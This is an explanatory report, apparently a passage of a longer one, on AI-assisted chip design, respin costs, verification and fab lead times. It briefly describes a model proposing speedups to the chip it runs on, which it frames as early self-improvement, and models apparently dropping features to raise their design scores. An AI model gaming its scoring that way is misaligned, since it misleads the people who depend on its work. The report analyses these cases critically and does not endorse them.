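OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting from the first hiring for the team. Both counts end at the tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's count therefore starts around February 2025, about when the engineers began using o3-mini, which was probably the start of detailed design. In the summary at the top of its June announcement, OpenAI describes the nine months as "from design to production", but production required much more than the tape-out.

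| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and planning the chip |
| Early 2025 | Engineers start using o3-mini on the design |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Tests begin on the first finished chips |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip |
| August 2026 | First published benchmarks; a revised version is already in the fab |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
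| 2027 | Production rises, with most of the output late in the year |

The project takes about 34 months, from February 2025 to late 2027, when most of the chips should exist. Design took nine of those months, so an AI that had done all of it instantly would have shortened the project by about a quarter.

It is hard to say how much time the AI saved in those nine months, since nobody designed the same chip without it. OpenAI attributes the speed to its models, Broadcom's experience and close work between its own hardware and software teams. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very good team.

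### Design Conductor, from a brief to a layout

In OpenAI's project, engineers gave the models one circuit after another. Verkor, a startup, has instead tried to have an AI agent design a whole processor core. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word brief and received a finished layout 12 hours later. The core follows RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes.

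The agent first wrote a design proposal and checked it for mistakes, working out by hand what each part of the processor would do at each clock tick. Then it wrote the RTL, a test for each module, and a test of the whole core, which ran real programs on the simulated design and on a trusted RISC-V simulator and compared every result. Early on, one of the core's storage cells held a wrong value. The agent wrote a short script to search the record of signals and found that after a jump the core was still executing instructions it should have thrown away. It fixed this, then read the timing reports and reworked the RTL to shorten the slowest paths. It settled on a fast multiplier design that nobody had told it to use.

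The result was modest. The core runs at 1.48 GHz against a target of 1.6 GHz, and it scores about the same as a 2011 Intel laptop chip on a standard benchmark. The layout uses an academic 7-nanometre design kit, meant for research and teaching, so no fab could have made the chip without changes. People had also made many design decisions in those 219 words, including the instruction set, the five-stage structure, the clock target, the tools, and the simulator that defined correct behaviour. Some in the industry objected that public RISC-V cores were probably in the training data of the underlying models. Krishna and colleagues call this specious, but the worry is reasonable because this is one of the most widely published kinds of processor.

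Their second system, described in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), gives a better answer. It used models released in April 2026 to design an accelerator that, as far as the team knew, did not yet exist. The accelerator was for TurboQuant, an algorithm Google had publicised in March. TurboQuant compresses the KV cache, a language model's notes on the text so far, to less than a quarter of its usual size. The agent received the TurboQuant papers, an existing software version and a one-page request. About 80 hours later it had produced an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units, laid out for a large FPGA at 125 MHz. Verkor reported the result roughly six weeks after Google's announcement.

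This time people said what the block was for, which FPGA to use and how many bits to keep, and suggested where the block might sit in the system. The agent explored the architecture. It found that a fast circuit it had designed for exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs, and replaced the formula. The testing was less thorough than is standard in industry. Because few servers were available, the agent could run a whole language model through the simulated design only on texts of 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while real uses involve many thousands.

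Longer tests can catch faults that shorter ones miss. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents improved a RISC-V core over many versions while running it on a physical FPGA. The final design did 12% more work per clock tick than the published figure for NaxRiscv, a strong open-source core. One change to the part of the core that guesses which way a program will branch made the core slip into a permanently slower state on the 238th repetition of the benchmark, so a simulation of a few dozen repetitions would have missed the fault. The agents traced the cause in the RTL and chose a fix.

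A few designs of this kind have reached a fab. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with consumer AI products, directed agents that designed a small network and proved its central theorem by computer. The design taped out five weeks after the work began, on a community shuttle, a service that puts many small designs on one mask set and splits the cost.

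### Redwood

In August 2026 Architect Labs presented Redwood, an accelerator for running language models on robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. The company's AI system then produced the performance model, the RTL, the tests, the formal proofs, the firmware and the kernels in under two weeks, without human intervention below the specification, according to *Redwood* (2026). Every block reached 95% coverage, which measures how much of the design the tests exercised but not whether they would have caught a subtle fault.

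When the architects changed the specification, the system had a new version checked and running in under 48 hours. This was possible because Redwood exists only as a configuration on an FPGA.

Architect Labs also says that Redwood is 3.4 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, but that figure is a projection because nobody has made the chip. Redwood was slower in the measured comparison. The Russian-language article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that the FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens a second at 250 MHz with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, while the Jetson produced 28 at 1,020 MHz with the same model.

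The company then estimated that the same design, made as a chip with Samsung's 8-nanometre technology, the same class as the Jetson's, would produce 49 tokens a second on 1.335 watts. The Jetson produces 28 tokens a second on 2.59 watts. The chip would therefore be 1.75 times as fast and use 1.94 times less power, which works out to 3.4 times as many tokens per joule.

The projected speed is almost exactly the FPGA result scaled up to the Jetson's 1,020 MHz clock, assuming everything else speeds up in proportion (12.1 × 1,020 / 250 ≈ 49.4). A real chip may reach that clock speed, since fixed circuits are much faster than an FPGA's. But memory doesn't automatically speed up with the processor, and the speed of text generation usually depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Redwood keeps data close to the arithmetic units, which should help. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip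 beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the power figure comes from a model Architect Labs calibrated with measurements from the FPGA. The company is now preparing a version for manufacture at TSMC, which will test the estimate.

### What Qwen did for Redwood

Architect Labs ran another experiment, which it calls an early step toward recursive self-improvement. Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, was already running on Redwood. The engineers made it one of the models their design system could consult and had it search for ways to speed up its own operations. It found several possible improvements to the circuit's timing and the kernels.

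A model did help to improve the design of the hardware it runs on, and on an FPGA that improvement could be running within days. Of all the cases so far, this comes closest to a program altering its own hardware. It is still a small step, because Qwen proposed changes within an existing architecture and did not write the specification or the original design. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* gives no figure for how much faster the options made Redwood, and it describes the experiment as much narrower than what people usually mean by autonomous self-improvement.

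The feedback loop is also weak, because a better Redwood runs the same Qwen model faster but doesn't make it more capable. Someone would have to train a stronger model, and Redwood is a low-power chip for inference. The loop would be stronger at a company like OpenAI, which trains the models, designs the chip and has already run one of its own coding models on samples of that chip, Jalapeño. But Jalapeño is also built to run models, not train them.

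### Who chooses the architecture

People contributed only the specification for Redwood, and Architect Labs has since tried to hand part of that work to AI too. In its next project, Frostbite, people chose the programs that a new general-purpose processor should run well, and AI agents chose the architecture. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, the agents read papers, built models in Python and picked an unusual approach based on a mathematical idea from 1990. In this approach, a program is a network of nodes, and the chip computes by rewriting connected pairs. These pairs never overlap, so the chip can rewrite many at once.

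In simulation, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core that the company says it can't name for legal reasons. The advantage was 6.02 times on the ten programs used to tune the design, 3.83 times on the 15 that the agents had not seen, and 1.15 times in the worst case. The agents' first plan was 141 pages long, and the team eventually deleted it because many of its numbers were physically impossible.

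Some researchers think computer architecture in general is ready for automation. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) describes AI pipelines that read the research literature, propose new mechanisms when given a description of a problem, and build performance models to test them in minutes instead of months. The title refers to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go.

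The rules of chess determine who has won, but a chip architect has to predict what people will want to compute when the chip arrives. *Redwood* justifies its whole approach by noting that architects commit to a design years before chips exist in volume, while AI workloads change within months. Shortening the design stage narrows that gap, but the time needed for manufacturing remains. A company that knows its own future models can predict better than an outsider, which is one reason OpenAI designed a chip.

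Someone must also define a good chip, and an AI will take that definition literally. OpenAI asked successive models either to speed up two small open-source processors or to design replacements from written requirements. Designs scored zero if they gave wrong results or grew to more than 16 times the original area. With about the same budget, all five models scored higher when they designed from scratch. This may be partly because the requirements let them leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and some extra instructions, that add little speed on the test programs but that a customer might have wanted. Thompson's search in the 1990s exploited its scoring in a similar way, and AlphaChip's critics found a similar gap between its score and the quality of the finished chip.

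### How much of the design step AI can do

An AI can now, in days, do nearly all of the work of turning a written specification for a small chip into a layout. For the large chips that leading models run on, people have still done the architecture and most of the integration, while AI has improved selected circuits, checked them and written software. Jalapeño's main die is roughly 800 square millimetres, about as large as a fab can print in one piece. Design Conductor's first core, without its memory, covers 0.0028 square millimetres, so about 300,000 of them would fit on that die. But a big AI chip consists largely of repeated units, so the difference in difficulty is smaller than the difference in area.

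The same models are improving quickly. A few months after its first system, Verkor's second took on a job using 12 times as much computing, by cost. The remaining technical gap may therefore close sooner than the gap in trust. Krishna and colleagues found that the main bottleneck with their newer system was human review of its output. The only remedy they had found was for the human designers to think through the key constraints beforehand.

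Nothing technical prevents a company from letting an AI approve its own design and send it to the fab. But the company would risk a mask set and months of waiting on a design that no person fully understood. People accept AI-written software partly because they can replace a bad program the same afternoon. Redwood's 48-hour revisions are also easy to replace, but only while the design is still on an FPGA.

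## Why can a finished chip not be redesigned, and what does a mistake cost?

A fab builds a chip in layers from the bottom up and cannot take them apart again, so approving a design commits a company to those layers. Engineers can still edit the design files after tape-out, but putting an edit into silicon requires new masks and new wafers.

### How the layers lock each other in

Most masks are quartz plates, but the newest chip-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light and need patterned mirrors instead. An electron beam draws the pattern on each mask, which can take many hours. The mask maker then checks it for flaws, since the printing machine would copy them onto every chip. A leading-edge chip needs many dozens of masks. Apart from small repairs, the pattern on a finished mask is permanent, so changing a layer of the chip means buying a new mask.

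The fab has a short time to correct a bad print on a wafer. It can measure the pattern in the light-sensitive coating and, if the pattern is out of line, strip the coating off and print again. Once the fab has etched the pattern into the material underneath, it can't put that material back.

The fab makes the transistors first. It carves the silicon into fins or thin sheets, adds atoms of other elements to control how they conduct, and builds the gates that switch them. Some of these steps heat the wafer to around 1,000°C. The fab then builds the wiring one level at a time. For each level, it lays down insulation, etches trenches and holes into it, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat.

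The copper wiring and its insulation survive only up to about 400°C, so the fab can't add transistors the way it made the first ones. The heat would destroy the wiring and drive copper atoms into the silicon, where they would ruin the existing transistors.

Engineers can edit a finished chip in one way, by using a focused ion beam to cut individual wires and deposit new ones. Chip companies do this to test a correction before they pay for masks. But the work takes hours per chip, so it is impractical for a fleet of a hundred thousand, and it can only reconnect existing transistors.

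### Ways around a fault

The cheapest response to a design fault is to avoid using the faulty part. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong because a permanent lookup table on the chip lacked a few entries. Programmers wrote code that checked for risky divisors and, when it found one, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which leaves the answer the same but avoids the missing entries. This workaround slowed division and protected only the programs that included it. Intel corrected the table in new chips, offered to replace the old ones, and took a charge of about $475 million.

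In 2014 Intel found a fault in some Haswell processor instructions that help parallel parts of a program share memory. It switched the instructions off with a microcode update. The chips kept working, but their owners lost a feature that Intel had advertised.

Spare parts help with random defects. A memory array normally has a few extra rows and columns. If a test machine finds a bad row, it blows fuses that redirect the row's address to a spare. Large chips do the same with whole processing units. The silicon of Nvidia's H100 GPU has 144 of its main processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so a chip with a defective block can still be sold. Spares don't help with a design error, because every copy of the block contains the same error.

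Designers scatter spare, unconnected gates across the layout so that they can fix some design errors in later chips, though not in finished ones. If the logic later needs another gate or two, they redraw some of the wiring to connect the nearest spares and buy new masks for only the metal layers that changed. The fab can use the new masks on wafers it held back after the transistor stage, which saves time as well as money. A metal-only change can correct a wrong condition or a missing signal, but it can't add a large multiplier or a bigger memory. To allow larger changes after manufacture, designers would have to build in a region of FPGA logic and accept the larger area and lower speed that Kuon and Rose measured.

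### The price of a new mask set

Fabs rarely publish their prices, so most public cost figures come from companies that sell design tools or are developing them. Krishna and colleagues put a mask set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process at more than $30 million. They estimate that a whole chip project costs more than $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* gives a consistent figure of tens of millions of dollars for a 3-nanometre mask set. Schirrmeister, Horner and Koelling (2025) write in *10 Tips for First-Pass Silicon Success in AI Chip Development* that a custom AI chip can easily cost more than $100 million on an advanced process.

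By Krishna and colleagues' figures, a complete new mask set costs $30 million, which adds about 7.5% to the cost of a $400 million project. A company that makes a million chips would pay an extra $30 per chip, while one that makes a thousand would pay an extra $30,000 per chip.

For a big producer, delay usually costs more. If a chip has two years on the market before its successor arrives on a fixed date, a nine-month delay takes away more than a third of its time on sale. On a one-year cycle, the same delay would leave only three months, and Siemens warns that a single respin can wipe out an entire product cycle.

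### How often the first version fails

The *2026 Functional Verification Study* is the latest in a series of surveys that Siemens' chip-design software business runs with the Wilson Research Group. Functional verification means checking that a design does what it should. The survey covered 604 people, 320 working on ASICs and other manufactured chips and 284 on FPGA projects.

Only 5% of the first group reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version back from the fab was fit for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' announcement of the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that the overwhelming majority needed more than one round of fabrication. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes up the study, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the rate was around 30% for many years, then 24%, then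 14%.

Five per cent of 320 is 16 people. In a random sample of 320, chance would move the result by about 2.4 percentage points either way, so it probably doesn't explain a fall of more than nine points, though a change in who answered might.

Until 2022 the survey recruited from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens' own training site, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). Since 2024 it has used an outside supplier of qualified participants, so the older figures describe a somewhat different population, and the fairest comparison is between 2024 and 2026. Even that comparison is weakened because many participants in 2024 skipped certain questions. The 2026 sample also includes many processor, GPU and AI accelerator projects, so the 5% may describe AI chips better than chips in general. The 5% is a share of participants,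 some of whom may have worked on the same chip.

Siemens sells verification tools and benefits if its customers think verification is getting harder, but it warns that the study doesn't establish a cause for the decline. It reports that logic and functional errors are still a major reason for respins, alongside faults in firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* ranks the causes from the 2022 survey in this order: logic, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking, and yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

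Observers have offered other explanations for the fall. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins in the 2024 survey resulted from design errors caused by specification changes. Matt Graham of Cadence said that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Many newcomers, such as carmakers and cloud companies, are also designing chips without decades of experience. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that there are too few leading-edge chips to account for the fall, though they often get the blame.

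Some respins are deliberate. Schirrmeister said some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. An early version gives programmers a real chip to work on while the hardware team prepares the next one, so the projects outside the 5% didn't necessarily go wrong.

### What respins add to the schedule

The announcement doesn't say how many rounds of fabrication were needed by the 95% of projects that needed more than one. If all of them had succeeded in the second round, the average across all projects would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.95 rounds, the lowest possible. If each later round instead had a 50% chance of success, a project that failed the first time would need two more rounds on average, and the overall average would be 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9.

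On Jalapeño's timetable, a respin that changes every layer would add about nine months, three to find and correct the faults and six to make new chips. If a metal-only respin halves the manufacturing time, it would add about six months in total.

| Assumption about projects that fail the first time | Expected rounds | Months added, metal-only respins | Months added, full respins |
|---|---|---|---|
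| All succeed in the second round | 1.95 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Half succeed in each later round | 2.9 | 11.4 | 17.1 |

The fall from 14.4% to 5% has a small effect on the schedule. With the first assumption and full respins, the 2024 rate would add 7.7 months instead of 8.6, a difference of less than four weeks. The number of rounds that the other projects need has a much larger effect.

An engineer can undo a software change in minutes. Changing a leading AI model is slower, and so closer to changing a chip, because a training run takes about three months. But developers can test most ideas on small models first, and they can reuse the same computers after a failed run. FPGA designs such as Redwood, which can be revised in 48 hours, are nearly as easy to change as software.

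The difference is greatest for methods that learn by trial and error. Thompson's search of 5,000 generations would take 3,750 years on newly manufactured chips, at nine months a generation. An AI that designs fixed chips therefore has to learn almost entirely from models of chips.

### Could better checking make failure rare?

Companies would avoid much of this cost if they found every fault before tape-out, and they already have several powerful methods for finding faults. Simulation, which Design Conductor used, lets engineers inspect every signal. But it is slow, so large projects also use emulators, special machines that run the design faster.

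Formal proof can cover cases too numerous to test one by one. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. A proof tool can show that the circuit is correct for every pair, often very quickly. A whole processor usually has too many possible states for this, so engineers prove selected properties of selected parts. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that, in the 2024 survey, projects that used formal verification had fewer respins, though some of that difference may reflect the kind of team that uses it.

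An FPGA prototype runs the chip's logic on real hardware, fast enough to try out its software. Siemens and Nvidia used one to run several tens of trillions of clock ticks in a few days, whereas simulation and emulation reach a few billion at best in a practical time. A chip running at 1.5 GHz runs ten trillion ticks in less than two hours, and a fleet of 10,000 such chips does so in under a second. Prototype testing would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a hundred trillion ticks, but the fault would then appear somewhere in the fleet about every seven seconds.

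FPGA teams can test on the same kind of hardware they ship, but bugs still get past these checks. According to Siemens, 98% of the FPGA participants in the 2026 survey reported at least one non-trivial bug that had escaped into production. These teams can often correct a bug by loading a new configuration, so they have less reason to find every one before release.

Other faults, such as timing errors, depend on the finished silicon. At 1.5 GHz a clock tick lasts 667 picoseconds, and design software adds up the estimated delays along each path to check that its signal arrives in time. If the real transistors are 5% slower than the fab's model predicts, a path that should have taken 640 picoseconds takes 672, and the signal is late. The owner can fix this by running the chip at a lower clock speed. A signal that arrives too early is worse, because it can overwrite a value before the next storage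 cell has captured it, and slowing the clock doesn't delay the signal.

Noise and heat depend on what the chip is doing. When thousands of multipliers start at once, the surge of current briefly lowers the supply voltage and slows the circuits. Signals on neighbouring wires also interfere with each other. Hot spots raise the resistance of the wires and speed up ageing, and where they form depends on the software, the package and the cooling. Engineers simulate these effects, but only for the workloads they think of.

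Manufacturing variation adds to the uncertainty. The smallest parts of a transistor are only dozens of atoms across, so no two transistors are exactly alike. Designers rely on the fab's statistical model of these differences, which is based on limited experience when the process is new. They can't test any of these effects on an FPGA prototype, because its signals run through different transistors at a much lower clock speed.

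Some physical faults take years to show. In 2011 Intel stopped shipping a support chip for its newest processors because one transistor, in the clock circuit for some of the disk connections, ran at too high a voltage and slowly degraded. The logic was correct and the chips worked when new. Intel fixed the fault by changing a metal layer, but expected to spend about $700 million on repairs and replacements.

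Designers leave safety margins for such effects, and most chips don't suffer anything so expensive. It is therefore reasonable to hope that better checking will cut respins, especially those caused by logic errors, since an AI can write tests and attempt proofs around the clock. The low success rate in 2026 is weak evidence against this, because Siemens found that while 82.8% of participants used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work.

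A proof, however, can only show that a circuit has the properties somebody wrote down. Foster noted in the write-up of the 2022 study that engineers often complain of wrong, incomplete or changing specifications. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a chip can pass its tests and proofs and run its software in emulation, yet fail when the parts of the whole system interact under real conditions.

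If AI prevented 70% of respins, the average delay from full respins would fall from 8.6 months to 2.6 in the most favourable row of the table. A company could also use the AI to reach tape-out sooner. Verification takes about 49% of project time in Siemens' survey, so halving it would shorten a two-year project by about six months. Even with perfect checking, the design would still have to go through the fab once.

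## How long does it take to make a new chip, and where are people still needed?

A leading-edge fab takes about four months to manufacture a chip. A new AI chip design usually goes through the fab at least twice before it fills a data centre, first to make samples for testing and then to make the chips for sale.

### From tape-out to a working data centre

Chip companies have to commit well before their chips arrive. TSMC asks them how many wafers they will need each quarter, tells them how many they will get, and then collects payment, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. Payment is now due about six months before manufacturing starts, and fabrication and packaging then take four to six months. Booking can overlap with design, so it doesn't have to lengthen the project. But an AI that finished a design ahead of schedule would still have to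 wait for its manufacturing slot.

After tape-out, the mask maker needs a few weeks to write and check the masks. Wafer processing comes next, and estimates of how long it takes vary. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, said it takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips (quoted by the engineering site EmbeddedRelated). The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus uses a figure of 120 days for a typical 2-nanometre fab (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Ishimaru, a Rapidus engineer, gives a figure of nearly six months in an abstract in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Rapidus markets itself on speed, so it benefits if other fabs look slow, but 120 days is about 17 weeks, the middle of the trade body's range for advanced chips.

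Meanwhile, memory makers produce the high-bandwidth memory in their own fabs by stacking thin memory chips and wiring them together vertically. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several stacks side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a larger board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The trade body says packaging and testing take up to six weeks, while ECIA, which represents electronic component distributors, says four to eight.

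Engineers then power up the samples, look for faults, adapt the software and run the chips hot for long periods. After that, the fab makes the chips in volume. A company can order the volume wafers before it has finished testing, which saves months but risks scrapping them if the design has to be revised.

| Stage after tape-out | Months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1 | 1 |
| Sample wafers | 4 | 5 |
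| Packaging and testing the samples | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Trials and qualification | 3 | 9.5 |
| Volume wafers | 4 | 13.5 |
| Packaging and testing | 1.5 | 15 |
| Building and installing servers | 2 | 17 |

The figures for masks, trials and servers are rough assumptions, and the table shows each stage starting only after the previous one ends. OpenAI's plan for Jalapeño overlaps some stages and leaves about 13 months between tape-out and the first deployment.

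Finished chips can also sit unused until a data centre is ready for them. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company checks the progress of customers' data centres and server racks to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

### Why wafers take months

A wafer spends most of its time in the fab waiting for a machine. The trade body counted up to 1,400 processing steps in 2021, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives a figure of about 5,000 for a modern fab. Every layer needs a similar series of steps, so a wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, and a breakdown of one machine delays wafers at every stage of completion.

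Engineers measure the pace of chip fabrication in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, said in 2017 that fabs average 1 to 1.5 days and the best take 0.8. Some other estimates are two days or more. A chip with 80 layers at 1.5 days each takes 120 days.

The queues are long because the machines are busy. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, wafers arrive at a machine at random and take varying times to process. The average wait is then the average processing time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. If the machine is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the average processing time (0.8 / 0.2). At 96.6%, it is about 28 times (0.966 / 0.034).

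TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Its wafers wait far less than 28 times their processing time, because a fab has many machines of each kind and plans when wafers arrive. The utilization of a whole fab also differs from that of each machine. But the model explains why a fab can't easily be both full and fast. EmbeddedRelated notes that a fab could cut production time to nearly the minimum by making fewer wafers, which no chipmaker wants to do during a shortage.

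Processing wafers in batches adds to the wait. Wafers travel in pods of 25, and some machines process several pods at once. Suppose a furnace holds four pods and a pod arrives every hour. The first pod waits three hours for the others. Then all four reach the next machine together, and three of them have to queue again.

A customer can pay a large premium for a "hot lot" that goes to the front of every queue, though Culpium reports that the fab doesn't guarantee one. This helps a company that needs samples quickly, but it can't speed up a whole industry, because a hot lot moves faster by making other wafers wait.

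The fab also has to learn how to make each chip well. On a new process, many of the chips on the first wafers don't work, so engineers look for the cause, change a setting and check later wafers. The trade body estimates that raising yield and volume takes around 24 weeks. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says that reaching a commercial yield after tape-out took three to six months on older technologies and takes about a year on advanced ones.

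This learning is slow partly because some faults show up only on a finished wafer. If a wafer takes 120 days to go through the factory, engineers can run three full experiments a year in which each builds on the last, or seven if it takes 50 days. They also test many changes at once and send some wafers through only a few steps, so the number of lessons is much higher.

### Processing wafers one at a time

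Rapidus, founded in 2022 with backing from the Japanese government, wants to process wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches. It aims to finish a 2-nanometre wafer in 50 days instead of 120, or 15 days for an urgent lot. Other large chipmakers already print and etch wafers one at a time but use batches for steps such as oxidation, cleaning and annealing (heating the wafer to repair its crystal), according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*.

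A single wafer doesn't have to wait for a batch to fill, and engineers can measure it after each step and use the result on the next wafer. But each machine processes fewer wafers per hour. Suppose a bath cleans 50 wafers in 15 minutes, while a single-wafer machine takes two minutes for each. The first wafer is done after two minutes instead of 15, but the fiftieth is done after 100. The fab would need about seven of these machines to keep up with one bath. The machines are also more complex and expensive, and moving wafers individually takes extra equipment. Tom's Hardware warns that without enough machines, the method could slow production.

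Atsuyoshi Koike, who runs Rapidus, told EE Times (*Rapidus Set to Open 2-nm Pilot Fab, CEO Says*, 2024) that TSMC and Samsung can't copy its single-wafer processing because all their engineers believe batch machines are more productive. Those engineers may be right for a fab that sells every wafer it can make. But in *Japan's New Semiconductor Offensive*, Koike recalls that Trecenti, a chipmaker he launched in 2000, halved the standard manufacturing time with single-wafer processing, though its chips were far simpler than today's.

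Rapidus's 50-day figure is still a target. The company had made working test circuits by July 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) reports that it hadn't published a yield or signed a customer for volume production. Rapidus plans to start at about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. A nearly empty fab has short queues whatever method it uses, so the target can't be fairly tested until the fab is full.

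### How long a new fab takes

A full fab can take on a new chip only by making less of something else. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that building a fab takes two to three years and reaching full production takes another one to two, with no shortcuts. In July he said that developing a new process technology, building capacity for it and ramping up takes five to seven years.

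Rapidus's fab fits Wei's range. Workers broke ground in September 2023 and finished the clean room in 2024. The company plans to begin mass production in the second half of its 2027 financial year, at least four years after breaking ground. TSMC also faces a long wait between construction and production. It had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). That leaves at least 14 months for installing machines, testing them and qualifying the process.

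Elon Musk's proposed Terafab in Texas will show whether a rich newcomer can go faster. Tesla and SpaceX announced it in early 2026. Musk aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, which would be faster than the three to five years that Wei's figures imply, though he acknowledges the dates are quite uncertain. LaPedus reports in *Foundryecosystem Report* that the first phases would cost an estimated $55 billion.

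So far, chipmakers have mostly used extra money to build more fabs at once, and each fab still takes years. TSMC built or converted nine fab sections a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an earlier average of four. Converting existing machines is quicker than building a new fab. Chips of the 3-nanometre class need 85% to 90% of the same machines as the older 5-nanometre class, so TSMC has been switching some lines over, though each switched line makes fewer of the older chips.

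### One supplier of printing machines

Every leading-edge fab depends on machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that makes them. A standard one costs $180 million. The newest type, which prints finer patterns, costs $400 million, and TSMC plans to do without it until at least 2029.

An AI company that wants more chips therefore depends on the plans of a chain of other companies. It orders from a chip designer, which orders from TSMC, which orders from ASML, which orders mirrors and lasers from specialised suppliers. Each company is reluctant to expand until its customer commits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is fairly relaxed about these bottlenecks. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says Manufacturing Bottlenecks Are a ‘2–3 Year Problem’* (2026), he calls them a two-to-three-year problem and says that if he can convince TSMC,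 "ASML will be convinced".

TSMC's finance chief likewise said in July that he foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, because the company works with toolmakers well in advance. An analyst on the same call noted that ASML had just announced more capacity for 2028. Orders placed early enough do get filled, but if an AI suddenly wanted ten times as many chips, nobody would have had any warning.

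### Capacity in late 2026

In late 2026 the queue for leading-edge chips is long. Culpium reported early in the year that large customers were booking TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity two to three years ahead. But capacity is growing quickly. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC could reach 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than the market expected. According to the same report, TSMC could reach nearly 100,000 a month at 2 nanometres by the end of the year. Wei expects 2-nanometre capacity to more than double again in 2027. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development.

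Packaging capacity is just as tight. Wei said in July that the shortage "limits my customers' growth" and that he would welcome competitors taking some of the work. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, although TSMC is on course to expand capacity by an average of 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. LaPedus cites a forecast that the shortage will begin to ease slightly by 2027. A newer method, which would package chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, has been delayed from 2028 to the second half of 2029 at the earliest, according to Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report May 2026* (2026).

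TrendForce reported that TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona might not break ground until the third quarter of 2026, so AI chips made in Arizona that need CoWoS packaging would still rely on Taiwan.

Memory chips are also in short supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the largest cloud companies would spend even more on data centres if the world had enough advanced logic and memory fabs. Worldwide sales of memory chips in the first quarter of 2026 were 236% higher than a year earlier, according to LaPedus. Fabs can't have expanded that fast, so most of the rise must come from higher prices. Wei mentioned one memory company with a gross margin of 86%.

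These shortages limit what a better design can achieve. Suppose an AI designs a chip that does twice as much work per wafer. If its maker can get only as many wafers as before, total computing power from new chips at most doubles. It rises by less if there isn't enough packaging and memory to match.

### What runs without people

A modern fab already automates most of the work people associate with a factory. Vehicles hanging from ceiling tracks carry sealed pods of wafers, robot arms inside the machines load the wafers, and software decides where each pod goes and which recipe each machine runs. In normal operation, hardly anyone touches a wafer.

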